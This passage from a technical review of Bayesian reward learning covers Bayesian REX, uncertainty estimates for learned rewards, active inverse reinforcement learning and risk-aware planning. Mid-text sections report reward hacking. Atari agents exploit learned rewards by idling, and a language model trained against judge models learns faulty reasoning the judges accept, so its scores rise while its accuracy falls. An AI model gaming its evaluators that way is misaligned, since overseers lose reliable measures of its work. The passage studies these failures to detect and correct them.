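AVRIL and QVIRL speed up inference by approximating the posterior. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) speeds it up by using a different kind of data. The learner receives several demonstrations, which may all be poor, and a record of which ones a person prefers. To score a candidate reward, it adds up the reward along each demonstration and checks whether the preferred ones have higher totals, which requires no planning. By contrast, Brown and colleagues estimate that Ramachandran and Amir's approach would take more than ten hours on a GPU to generate a single sample for Atari games.

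Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX) builds on T-REX, an earlier algorithm that fits a single reward network to ranked demonstrations.

### The ranking likelihood

Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the list of pairs in which the person prefers demonstration $\tau_j$ to $\tau_i$, and let $R(\tau)$ be the sum of the rewards along a demonstration. The likelihood is

$$P(\mathcal{P}\mid R)=\prod_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{P}}\frac{\exp(\beta R(\tau_j))}{\exp(\beta R(\tau_i))+\exp(\beta R(\tau_j))}$$

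This is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. It has the same form as the Boltzmann formula, with two whole demonstrations in place of the actions, and β now measures how reliable the preferences are.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features. The features sum to 3 and 1 over the worse demonstration and to 5 and 4 over the better one. With weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the returns are 2.6 and 6.2, so at β = 1 the observed preference has probability $1/(1+e^{-3.6})$, or 0.97. With weights of 0.8 and −0.6, the returns are 1.8 and 1.6, and the probability is 0.45.

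Rankings leave some of the same ambiguity as actions. Without discounting, potential shaping adds the same amount to the return of every demonstration that starts and ends in the same states, so it cannot change their order. A constant bonus per step can change the order when demonstrations differ in length. If one demonstration lasts 100 steps longer than another, a bonus of 0.01 per step changes the difference in their returns by 1. Brown and colleagues write that such shifts do not affect the likelihood, but this is true only when the demonstrations are equally long.

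The formula also treats every comparison as separate evidence. A full ranking of 12 demonstrations implies 66 pairwise preferences, and a person who misplaces one demonstration gets several of them wrong at once. The posterior would then be too confident.

Brown and colleagues compared the two kinds of data on 100 random 6 × 6 grids with four features, small enough for ordinary Bayesian IRL. The figures are the average value lost by following the policy for the posterior mean reward:

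| Data and method | 2 demonstrations | 5 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour, Bayesian IRL | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Ranked random behaviour, Bayesian REX | 1.779 | 0.421 | 0.019 | 0.006 |
| Random behaviour, Bayesian IRL | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.158 |
| Optimal behaviour, ranked above random behaviour, Bayesian REX | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 |

Ten ranked random walks were as informative as ten optimal demonstrations. Two ranked walks give the learner only one comparison, while an optimal demonstration also carries information about all the actions the demonstrator turned down. Bayesian IRL did badly on random behaviour because it assumed a nearly perfect demonstrator, with β = 50. The rankings came from the true reward and contained no mistakes, which favoured Bayesian REX.

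### Why each sample is cheap

For Atari games, the learner needs a neural network to turn the screen into features. Bayesian REX works as follows:

1. Train a network that turns each state $s$ into 64 features, φ(s), and then freeze it.
2. Run every demonstration through the network once, and store the sum of its features, $\Phi_\tau$.
3. Propose new reward weights $w$ by adding Gaussian noise to the current ones and rescaling them to length 1.
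4. Compute each demonstration's return as $w\cdot\Phi_\tau$, and from these returns the ranking likelihood.
5. Accept or reject the proposal with the Metropolis-Hastings rule, and go back to step 3.

Step 4 works because the reward is linear in the features: $\sum_s w\cdot\varphi(s)=w\cdot\sum_s\varphi(s)$. Each demonstration's total reward is the dot product of the 64 weights and its 64 stored sums. For 12 demonstrations, this takes 768 multiplications per proposal, however long the demonstrations are. Drawing 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop without using its GPU.

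The same shortcut gives a distribution over the return of any policy. The learner plays the policy 100 times, averages the feature sums, and takes the dot product with each sampled $w$.

The samples are less informative than their number suggests because consecutive ones are very similar. In most games, each proposal moves the weights by only about 0.04 on a sphere of radius 1. Brown and colleagues assume that the chain mixes rapidly.

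The network learns its features by training on five tasks. It predicts the player's action from two successive states, the next state's features from the current state's features, and the time between two states. It also reconstructs the screen and predicts which of two demonstration fragments comes from the better demonstration. This last task uses the rankings, and the likelihood uses them again, which is another reason to expect the posterior to be too narrow.

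### Atari scores

Brown and colleagues gave the learner 12 demonstrations from a partly trained game-playing agent, ranked by their true scores, and hid the score on the screen. They then trained new agents on the posterior mean reward and on the most probable (MAP) reward. GAIL, an imitation method that can't use rankings, received 10 demonstrations comparable to the best of the 12. The table gives average game scores over 30 games:

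| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX, mean | Bayesian REX, MAP | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 | 370 |

Both versions beat the best demonstration in every game. The learner can improve on the best example because it can infer from the rankings what makes one demonstration better than another. The comparison with T-REX doesn't isolate the benefit of a posterior, because T-REX also lacked the extra training tasks and squashed its rewards before passing them to the agent. The mean reward did much better than the MAP reward in Enduro, slightly worse in Beam Rider, and about as well or better in the other games.

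### Policies that exploit the learned reward

Longer games usually score higher, so a learned reward may simply pay the agent for staying alive. To test for this, Brown and colleagues used a policy that never does anything, which in some games survives until the emulator stops after about 100,000 frames. They compared it with four policies, A to D, saved at successive stages of training on the true score. Here are the predicted returns for D, the most trained, and for the idle policy, which always scores zero:

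| Game | D, mean | D, 5th percentile | Idle, mean | Idle, 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 57.6 | 31.5 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Enduro | 526.2 | 192.9 | 245.9 | −31.7 |
| Seaquest | 55.8 | 25.3 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 |
| Space Invaders | 150.5 | 63.8 | 18.8 | 3.8 |

In Beam Rider, the idle policy ranks well by its mean but poorly by its 5th percentile. Much of this gap is due to the length of the game. Per frame, the policy's mean is about 0.001 and its 5th percentile about −0.016, so a slight uncertainty about the reward for sitting still becomes huge when summed over 100,000 frames. In Seaquest, the posterior was confidently wrong about idling. Adding one ranked demonstration of idling corrected this and moved the mean to −321.7.

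A good policy can also have a low 5th percentile. The Breakout agent trained on the MAP reward scored 401, yet its 5th percentile was −370.2, far below the idle policy's. No demonstration had scored more than 32, so the learner had no evidence about the upper rows of bricks. After Brown and colleagues added one ranked game from this agent and one from the idle policy, the agent's 5th percentile rose to 289.1.

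A less prominent result is more worrying, because the worse of two agents got the higher predicted return. In 2,000 steps of Beam Rider, an agent trained on the MAP reward scored 649, while an agent trained on the true score scored 2,135. Under the posterior, the first agent's return had a mean of 68.1 and a 5th percentile of 38.1, against 36.7 and 19.5 for the second. Both ran for the same number of steps, so length can't explain the mistake. The first agent had been trained to do well under a reward from this same posterior, and the other sampled rewards shared that reward's features.

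### What a last-layer posterior leaves out

Suppose the network gives two different screens the same features. Then $w\cdot\varphi(s)$ is the same for both, whatever $w$ is, so every sample gives them equal rewards. The posterior therefore assigns probability 1 to the person valuing them equally, although no data supported this. More samples or a wider prior on $w$ would not change this.

The features matter in practice. When Brown and colleagues trained the features without the ranking task, the resulting agents scored 0 in Enduro and less than 200 in Beam Rider, although the sampler had the same rankings. Brown and colleagues state that their bounds are safe only if the features are good, and they leave detecting missing features to future work.

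Later work found the same weakness outside reward learning. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that last-layer methods ignore uncertainty about the features. *CLAPS* (2025) includes a stress test on inputs that differ from the training data but have similar features. Prediction errors changed substantially, but the last layer's contribution to the uncertainty stayed modest.

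Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) propose a partial remedy in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*. They measure how the network's output responds to changes in its earlier weights, and approximate this response by a linear function of the last-layer features. This widens the prior on the last layer, and they prove that the variance never falls below the standard one. With a single feature equal to 1 and a noise variance of 1, raising the prior variance from 1 to 4 raises the posterior variance after one observation from 0.5 to 0.8. After ten observations the two posterior variances are nearly equal, at 0.09 and 0.10. But the corrected variance still depends on the input only through its features, so two screens with identical features still get the same variance.

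### Ensembles and other approximations

An ensemble consists of several complete networks trained from different random starting points, so the features can differ between members. The disagreement between members is treated as uncertainty. However, each member is a best fit and not a draw from the posterior, so their spread is not guaranteed to match the posterior's.

Brown and colleagues tried both an ensemble of five T-REX networks and dropout, which imitates an ensemble by switching off random weights in the last layer. The ensemble put the idle policy's 5th percentile below those of policies A to D in all five games, while Bayesian REX did so in three and dropout in two. But the ensemble was worse at judging ordinary play, and in Seaquest it ranked the weakest trained policy first.

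In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) compared five approximations on 12 simulated control tasks, with up to 68 simulated preferences each. Their method keeps a Gaussian over 200 directions in the space of all the network's weights and updates it after each answer with a Kalman filter. Because it covers all the weights, the features can vary too. Last-layer MCMC, the approach of Bayesian REX, predicted held-out preferences about as well. A five-network ensemble came next, followed by a Gaussian approximation around the best fit (the Laplace approximation) and dropout. Last-layer MCMC took 780 minutes, compared with 12 for the filter, because it ran a new chain after every answer. The held-out comparisons came from the same pool of behaviour as the training data, so accuracy on them is little evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar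 policies.

For language models, *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ensembles of small networks on frozen features, ensembles that also adapt the language model, dropout, and a Bayesian linear last layer. The Bayesian layer came first in most settings, but it and the other frozen-feature method did worse than the rest when the features came from a general-purpose model not tuned for judging responses. All four methods had calibration errors below 0.1 for their predictions and below 0.01 for their confidence bounds. The error for the bounds counts only cases where the truth falls outside them, so a method could score zero just by making its bounds very wide.

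Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found that disagreement among ensemble members was only weakly correlated with actual error, and suspected that the members were too alike because they all started from one pretrained model. Sharing more of the network makes this worse, because members that train a common body tend to converge on the same function (*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, 2026).

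Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the consequence. Suppose each of $J$ members makes an error $c+u_j$, where $c$ is common to all and the $u_j$ are independent. Then

$$\text{error variance of the average}=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \text{expected disagreement}=\frac{J-1}{J}\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

A five-member ensemble with a shared variance of 1 and an individual variance of 0.1 has a disagreement of 0.08 and an error variance of 1.02. A five-member ensemble with no shared error and an individual variance of 1 has a disagreement of 0.8 and an error variance of 0.2. The second ensemble therefore has about a fifth of the error variance, even though its members disagree ten times as much.

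A model trained against an ensemble can learn to exploit these shared errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model to solve school mathematics problems, with several models judging its answers. Late in training, the judges' scores kept rising while the model's accuracy fell, because it had found patterns of faulty reasoning that most of the judges accepted.

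Afrin and Shihab prove that a shared error can't be detected from the members' scores alone, since the scores would be the same if the error were part of the true quality. Detecting it requires further assumptions or outside information, such as the ranked demonstration of idling that corrected the posterior in Seaquest.

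## Choosing which demonstration to ask for

In Seaquest, one extra demonstration of a player doing nothing corrected Bayesian REX's posterior, but the researchers had to notice the problem and supply the demonstration themselves. In active inverse reinforcement learning, the learner instead uses its posterior to decide what to ask for. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) introduced this idea in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to learn the reward from fewer samples by asking about specific states, rather than relying on whichever states the demonstrations cover.

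The learner repeats a loop:

1. Compute the posterior from the demonstrations so far, usually as a set of sampled rewards and their Q-values.
2. Score every possible question with an acquisition function, and ask the one with the highest score. A question is usually a state.
3. Record the answer. The demonstrator either names one action for that state or starts there and acts for several steps.
4. Update the posterior with Bayes' rule and go back to step 2, until the budget runs out or the learner is confident enough.

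Letting the learner choose its questions does not bias the posterior. Each choice depends only on earlier answers and not directly on the true reward, so its probability cancels in Bayes' rule, as the transition probabilities do. The learner normally picks each question as if it were the last, because planning a sequence of questions is intractable.

The best demonstration to ask for depends on the learner's aim. A biologist studying mice in a maze wants to know the reward itself, but an apprentice only needs to know enough to act well. Once the apprentice knows the best action in a state, it can stop asking about that state, even if the rewards there are still uncertain.

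### Policy entropy

Each sampled reward predicts a different set of action probabilities for the demonstrator. Lopes and colleagues choose the state where these predictions vary most:

$$\alpha(s)=H(\Pi_s\mid D)$$

Here $\Pi_s$ is the list of the demonstrator's action probabilities in state $s$, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If $\Pi_s$ has several possible values and takes the $i$-th with probability $p_i$, its entropy is $-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$ bits.

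*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the 2025 paper by Bajgar and colleagues, gives an example where this score picks the wrong state. The example has two states with two actions each, and β = 2. In the solved state, the first action is worth either 5 or 7, with equal probability, and the second is worth 1. In the undecided state, each action is independently worth 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1.

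| State | Demonstrator's probability of taking the first action | Learner's belief in this value |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 0.9997 | 0.50 |
| Solved | 0.999994 | 0.50 |
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Undecided | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Undecided | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The solved state has a policy entropy of 1.0 bit and the undecided state 0.86, so the learner requests a demonstration in the solved state. The best action there is already clear, and the answer will almost certainly be that one. On average, the answer provides about 0.00015 bits of information about the reward. An answer in the undecided state provides about 0.085 bits and lowers the apprentice's expected regret there from 0.09 to 0.02. Policy entropy measures the learner's uncertainty, but not how much an answer would reduce it.

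Lopes and colleagues proposed grouping similar probabilities into buckets before computing the entropy, a step the example omits. With ten equal buckets, both of the solved state's probabilities fall into the top one, so its score drops to zero. But if the better action is ahead by either 0.3 or 0.9, the demonstrator's probability of taking it is 0.65 or 0.86. These fall into different buckets, so the score is again 1 bit even though the best action is known.

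### Value at risk

Brown, Cui and Niekum (2018), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose questions by how badly the apprentice might do. Their score is a high percentile of its regret from each state:

$$\alpha(s)=\mathrm{VaR}_{0.95}\big(V^*(s)-V^{\pi_A}(s)\mid D\big)$$

where $\pi_A$ is the apprentice policy. The value at risk (VaR) at the 95% level is the regret that the apprentice exceeds under only 5% of the posterior. To compute it, the learner finds the optimal policy for the most probable reward, calculates that policy's regret under each sampled reward, and sorts the results. It stops asking when the highest score falls below a chosen threshold. Brown and colleagues suggest expressing the threshold as a percentage of the optimal return, which is easier to interpret, though it only makes sense if that return is positive.

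The paper compares value at risk with policy entropy on a small coloured grid. After the first question, a learner using policy entropy asks about another state next to a blue cell. But the agent cannot avoid blue cells from that side of the grid, so knowing their reward would not change what it does. A learner using value at risk asks about a state next to a yellow cell instead.

On random 8 × 8 grids with 48 features, choosing questions by value at risk reduced regret faster than choosing them by policy entropy or at random. Its advantage over random choice was larger when only a few states were informative. On one such grid, random questions required 3.45 times more demonstrations to bring the worst-case regret below 0.01. Brown and colleagues also simulated a robot learning where to place a vase and a spoon on a cluttered table. The robot made smaller placement errors when demonstrations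 were requested for the riskiest of 50 random table layouts than when the layout was chosen at random.

The weakness of this score is that regret from a state includes the apprentice's later mistakes. In another example from Bajgar and colleagues, two actions in state 1 both lead to state 2, one with a reward of +2 and the other with −2. In state 2, one action gives +10 and the other −10, and then the task ends. The learner does not know which action is which in either state.

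With γ = 0.9, the worst-case regret is 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 from state 1 and 20 from state 2, so the learner asks about state 1. (Bajgar and colleagues print the average regrets, which are half these values, but the choice is the same.) If the task is equally likely to start in either state, the apprentice's expected regret is 10.5. Learning the best action in state 1 lowers it to 9.5, while learning the one in state 2 would lower it to 1.

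The problem disappears if the demonstrator continues past the first action, because a demonstration that starts in state 1 also shows the choice in state 2. Longer demonstrations are often more natural too. A person can more easily drive in a simulator for a minute than label hundreds of unrelated snapshots. Cui and Niekum note in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (2018) that people are not used to choosing the best action in a single state without context.

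### Action entropy and the jail state

In 2023, Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed an acquisition function for whole demonstrations. The learner averages the action probabilities over its posterior to get a predicted policy $\hat\pi$. It then adds up the entropy of the predicted action along the demonstrations it expects from each starting state:

$$\alpha(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{s_t\in\tau}H\big(\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\,\Big|\,s_0\Big]$$

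where τ is a demonstration that starts in $s_0$. The learner therefore asks for the demonstration whose actions it finds hardest to predict.

Bajgar and colleagues built a 6 × 6 grid on which this fails completely. The agent can stay in place or move in four directions, but one corner is a "jail" that it can never leave. All five actions do the same thing in the jail, so a Boltzmann demonstrator picks each of them 20% of the time. The entropy is therefore log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits at every step of the demonstration, the highest possible with five actions, so the learner asks for a demonstration that starts in the jail. Behaviour there is the same under every reward function, so the posterior does not change and the learner keeps asking for the same demonstration forever.

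Actions can be hard to predict because the learner does not know the reward, or because the demonstrator chooses at random. Only the first kind of uncertainty shrinks when the demonstrator answers. For a single action, the information that the answer provides is

$$I(a;r\mid s)=H(\text{average policy})-\text{average of }H(\text{policy})$$

In the jail this is 2.32 − 2.32 = 0. By contrast, in a state where one of two actions is better by 1 but the learner does not know which, the predicted action has an entropy of 1 bit. If the learner knew the reward, the entropy would still be 0.53 bits at β = 2 because the demonstrator makes mistakes, so an answer provides 0.47 bits.

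### Information about the reward

The same idea works for whole demonstrations. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the starting state with the highest expected information gain (EIG) about the reward:

$$\alpha(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_{r}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\mid r,s_0}\big[\log p(\tau\mid r,s_0)-\log p(\tau\mid s_0)\big]$$

To estimate how much a demonstration from a given state would reveal about the reward, the learner draws rewards from the posterior and simulates demonstrations from that state under each one. It then compares each demonstration's probability under the reward that produced it with its average probability under all the sampled rewards. If the two are similar for every simulated demonstration, the learner can expect a demonstration from that state to reveal little about which reward is true.

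Simulating many demonstrations from every state takes a lot of computation, so Bajgar and colleagues run more simulations from states that could still have the highest score. On random 7 × 7 grids, this matched the simpler method with about half as many simulations.

They also compared whole demonstrations with single actions. For the same number of questions, the learner learned more from whole demonstrations. But demonstrations averaged 8.8 steps, and on the random grids the learner learned more from that many questions about single states than from one demonstration, because it could choose each state. Which is better therefore depends on how much effort each kind of answer requires from the demonstrator.

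### Information about regret

An apprentice does not need to know everything about the reward, so ideally it would choose the question that most reduces its expected regret. To do this exactly, it would have to compute a new posterior and a new policy for every possible answer to every question, which takes far too much computation. Bajgar and colleagues instead look for questions that provide information about the regret.

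Information about the total regret is the wrong thing to maximise when choosing a demonstration. Suppose that in some state one action is worth 0 and two others are worth +50 and −100, but the learner does not know which of those two is which. Each of them is worth −25 on average, so the learner takes the action worth 0. Because its regret is then certain to be 50, this score gives no value to a demonstration in that state, even though one would probably reveal how to gain 50.

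Their solution, PAC-EIG, compares the apprentice's action with each alternative separately. The immediate regret relative to action $a$ is

$$R^*(s,a)=\max\{0,\;Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s,\pi_A(s))\}$$

The learner sorts these values into three categories: zero, below ε(1 − γ), and at least ε(1 − γ). It then asks the question that provides the most information about the categories of all the states and actions. The threshold includes the factor 1 − γ because a loss of ε(1 − γ) at every step adds up to ε in a task that never ends. In the example above, the learner is uncertain which alternative belongs in the worst category, so asking the question is now useful.

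The "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". An apprentice meets this standard if, according to the posterior, its regret is less than ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = δ = 0.1, the learner must be 90% sure that its regret is below 0.1.

The categories don't distinguish between serious mistakes of different sizes. In the example with rewards of ±2 and ±10, a learner with a small ε would be indifferent between the two states, because both mistakes fall in the worst category. PAC-EIG also treats all states alike, including ones the apprentice rarely visits. For larger environments, Bajgar and colleagues suggest multiplying each immediate regret by the expected discounted number of visits to the state.

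### How many questions the theorem allows

Bajgar and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected number of questions that PAC-EIG needs to reach the PAC standard. Their proof has three steps:

1. If no policy meets the standard yet, there is a state where the apprentice's action is worse than the best one by at least ε(1 − γ), with probability at least δ divided by the number of states.
2. The apprentice takes the action that is most likely to be optimal, so there is also a fair chance that its action is right. The demonstrator would behave differently in these two cases, so an answer provides at least a certain minimum of information.
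3. The learner starts with a finite amount of uncertainty about the categories. Dividing it by the minimum information per answer gives the bound.

With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the result is

$$\frac{4\log(3)\,A^3(A-1)^4S^2}{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\big)^2}$$

For an 8 × 8 grid with 64 states, 5 actions, β = 2, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the numerator is about 5.8 × 10⁸ and the denominator about 3.9 × 10⁻⁵. The bound is therefore about 1.5 × 10¹³ questions, which would take over 450,000 years to answer at one per second.

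Bajgar and colleagues do not claim that the bound is tight, and the demonstrator's mistakes explain only part of its size. As β grows, the exponential term vanishes, but the bound is still about 5.8 × 10⁹, even though a perfect demonstrator would have to answer only once in each of the 64 states. The theorem is useful in practice because it guarantees that, if the learner's model of the demonstrator is correct, the learner will not get stuck as it does in the jail.

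### Results on gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues compared the acquisition functions on three kinds of grid, with 16 random versions of each and up to 150 questions:

| Grid | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 with a jail, β = 4 | Whole demonstrations | Both information methods found an optimal policy within 10 questions in all 16 runs. Action entropy always chose the jail. |
| 10 × 10 with two starting states, β = 4 | Single actions | PAC-EIG weighted by visits reached zero regret and the PAC standard by question 50. Value at risk and information about the reward did worse. |
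| 8 × 8 with any starting state, β = 2 | Single actions, or demonstrations of up to five steps | With single actions, value at risk roughly matched both information methods, and the other methods did worse. Action entropy stopped improving after about 50 questions. |

For the 10 × 10 grid, the theorem's bound is about 9 × 10¹² questions, so the learner needed around 200 billion times fewer.

Results on the two larger grids suggest that the choice of acquisition function matters more when the apprentice visits only part of the grid. This happens when the task has two starting states, and questions about the rest of the grid are then wasted. PAC-EIG without its weighting by visits did no better than value at risk. When the task can start anywhere, every state matters, and learning the reward is nearly the same as learning to act. Value at risk is then a good choice because it is simple to compute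 from samples the learner already has.

Computing the posterior took much longer than choosing the question. The learner ran its sampler again after each answer, which took about five minutes on the 10 × 10 grid. A person answering 50 questions would therefore wait about four hours.

### Active learning with QVIRL

Faster approximations of the posterior could shorten the wait, but only if their uncertainty is accurate enough to guide the questions. Bajgar and colleagues tested this in their 2026 paper on QVIRL. On random 8 × 8 grids, the learner started with one demonstration and asked for up to 30 more, each five steps long, choosing those it expected to be most informative about the reward. QVIRL did nearly as well as ValueWalk, their sampler. AVRIL did much worse and stopped improving after about 10 questions, which fits its overconfidence about rewards. AVRIL also has no distribution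 over Q-values, so Bajgar and colleagues had to draw rewards from its posterior and plan for each one, which would be impractical in larger environments.

In Lunar Lander, QVIRL again started with one demonstration. It then chose among 100 candidate states and received 10 steps of behaviour starting from the chosen one. Averaged over 10 runs, choosing states by information about the reward or by value at risk did substantially better than choosing at random. Of these tests of Bayesian querying, this is the only one in a continuous environment. The candidate states came from the demonstrator's own flights, so the learner could not ask about situations that a competent pilot never gets into. The test also relied on starting the simulator from any chosen state, which is not possible with a real spacecraft.

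### Searching a list of candidate rewards

A learner can need far fewer questions if it has a finite list of candidate rewards. In *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Melo and Lopes (2013) aim to rule out as many candidates as possible with each question. For each action in a state, the learner adds up the posterior probabilities of the candidates that make that action optimal. It then asks about the state where the action with the highest total has the smallest total compared with the top actions in other states.

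They prove that the learner identifies the right candidate with probability above 1 − δ after

$$t\ge\frac1\lambda\log\frac{|\mathcal H|}{\delta}$$

questions, where $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of candidates and λ depends on how often the demonstrator makes mistakes and how well the questions separate the candidates. Suppose there are 500 candidates and two actions, and the demonstrator errs 10% of the time but the learner assumes 20%. With δ = 0.1, the bound is about 91 questions in the most favourable case. Doubling the number of candidates adds only about seven.

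This bound is far smaller than the one for PAC-EIG because it relies on much stronger assumptions. The true reward must be on the list, and every candidate must have exactly one optimal action in each state. Any two states must also be connected by a chain of states in which at most one candidate's optimal action changes from each state to the next. The learner must also overestimate the demonstrator's error rate, since λ is zero if its estimate is exactly right. Still, the theorem allows for a demonstrator who makes mistakes. Bajgar and colleagues' claim that no earlier method for imperfect demonstrators had theoretical guarantees is therefore too strong, though their method is the first to bound the apprentice's regret.

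In their experiments, Melo and Lopes always included the true reward among 500 candidates. The learner needed only about 10 questions in a driving task with 16,875 states, and about 20 in a maze with 900 states. If each question ruled out half the remaining candidates, about nine questions would reduce 500 to one. The maze was probably harder because its candidate rewards were zero almost everywhere, so many of them led to similar behaviour. A longer list of candidates would not always help. If the list covered every possible policy, an answer in one state would give no information about the others, and the learner would have to ask about every state.

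### Changing the environment

One of the first section's two foragers likes fruit, and the other likes walking to trees. The learner can tell them apart by changing their environment, but not by asking any question. Suppose it diverts the path so that walking on leads straight home and ends the trip. The first forager now gets 0 for walking and 1 for berries, and with β = 1 she picks the berries 73% of the time. The second still gets 9 for walking and almost never picks them. A single trip on which the forager picks berries favours the first reward by about 2,200 to 1.

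Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the transition probabilities $T$ before each demonstration. It looks for the environment where even the best policy for its current beliefs has high expected regret:

$$\max_T\,\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_{R,T}-V^\pi_{R,T}\big]$$

The inner policy is optimal for the posterior mean reward. A learner using this rule tends to avoid environments where the goal is unreachable, because no policy has much regret there.

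One test used a maze with three goals and several strips of lava, where the learner could move the walls. The learner watched two demonstrations in each of three mazes, and its posterior mean then showed all three goals and most of the lava. When the maze stayed the same, the demonstrator always went to the nearest goal, so the learner never found the others. Placing walls at random did not work either, and some of those walls blocked the demonstrator completely.

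For larger tasks, Kleine Buening and colleagues replaced the posterior with a set of single reward estimates, one for each environment. They compared three ways of collecting 50 demonstrations, and measured performance in new environments on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator 100:

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
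| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged running robot) | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer (snake-like robot) | 69 | 53 | 44 |

On the two walking robots, most of the benefit came from having several environments, and choosing them carefully added no measurable improvement. Careful choice helped in the maze, where a well-placed wall can force the demonstrator to reveal a preference. In Swimmer, copying the demonstrator's actions scored 130, so inferring a reward was unnecessary.

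*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a guarantee on how quickly error falls. The learner cycles through a finite set of environments until its reward estimate is reliable, then requests each demonstration in the environment where it expects to learn the most. After n demonstrations, the error from using the learned reward across the set shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, regardless of how many environments the set contains. In environments outside the set, some error may remain permanently. In experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods it was compared with, including the approach of Kleine Buening and colleagues.

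### What the learner assumes about the answers

All the Bayesian methods above require a model of how the demonstrator answers. Most use the Boltzmann formula with a known β, and Melo and Lopes's method needs an upper limit on the error rate. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention inferring β along with the reward by sampling, but only as an option. The methods also assume that the demonstrator wants the same thing throughout and answers questions about unusual states as reliably as questions about familiar ones. This last assumption is doubtful because an active learner tends to ask about rare and difficult situations. Brown and colleagues found that their learner in a driving game asked more about uncommon situations as it received more demonstrations.

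The experiments provide little evidence about learning from real people's demonstrations. In the gridworld comparisons by Bajgar and colleagues, simulated demonstrators followed the Boltzmann formula with exactly the β that the learner assumed. Brown and colleagues used human demonstrations for the driving game, but they drove the car themselves and had no true reward to check the result against.

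A wrong β also affects when the learner stops asking. Suppose one of two actions is better by 1, and the learner stops once it is 95% sure which one is better. If it assumes β = 2, it stops as soon as one action has two more answers in its favour than the other, at which point it is 98% sure. If the true β is 0.5, it picks the wrong action 27% of the time.

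## Planning cautiously with a reward posterior

When a learner stops asking questions and starts acting, it is usually still uncertain about the reward. The optimal policy for the mean reward minimises expected regret, as the section on PolicyWalk explained, but it doesn't depend on how far the true reward might be from that mean. The learner would choose the same policy whether it was certain that a patch of ground gives a reward of 1 or thought −99 and 101 equally likely.

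How much caution matters depends on the stakes. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) compares a robot vacuum cleaner on an unfamiliar floor pattern with a self-driving car approaching an unfamiliar object on the road. The vacuum cleaner can plan for the average reward under the posterior, but the car should slow down or change lanes.

### Crossing a tile of unknown reward

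In a small example from the QVIRL paper by Bajgar and colleagues, the learner knows the reward of every tile on a grid except one. Its prior for that tile's reward has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. After seeing a single demonstration, it has to get from the bottom right corner to the goal in the top right corner, either by going straight up across the unknown tile or by taking a longer way round.

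Under the mean of QVIRL's posterior, crossing is worth 8.0 and going round is worth 5.2, so the apprentice crosses. If it instead maximises the mean minus two standard deviations, crossing is worth only 2.7 and it goes round. The route therefore depends on how many standard deviations the designer chooses to subtract. Each one lowers the value of crossing by about 2.65, so an apprentice that subtracted only one would still cross.

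Subtracting standard deviations also penalises the chance that the tile is much better than expected as heavily as the chance that it is much worse.

### Conditional value at risk

Two other measures describe only the low end of a policy's returns. At the 10% level, the value at risk (VaR), which the previous section used for choosing questions, is the return that a policy reaches or exceeds under at least 90% of the posterior. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst 10% of the posterior.

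Suppose the learner has ten equally likely reward samples and two policies:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Return under nine of the samples | 10 | 3 |
| Return under the tenth | −50 | 3 |
| Mean | 4 | 3 |
| VaR, 10% level | 10 | 3 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −50 | 3 |

A has the higher VaR, and still would if the bad return were −5,000, because VaR doesn't depend on how bad the returns beyond its threshold are. VaR is also hard to optimise. According to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), finding the policy with the best VaR is NP-hard for general reward distributions, although efficient methods exist for Gaussian ones.

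Brown, Niekum and Petrik therefore use CVaR. Their method, Bayesian robust optimisation for imitation learning (BROIL), maximises

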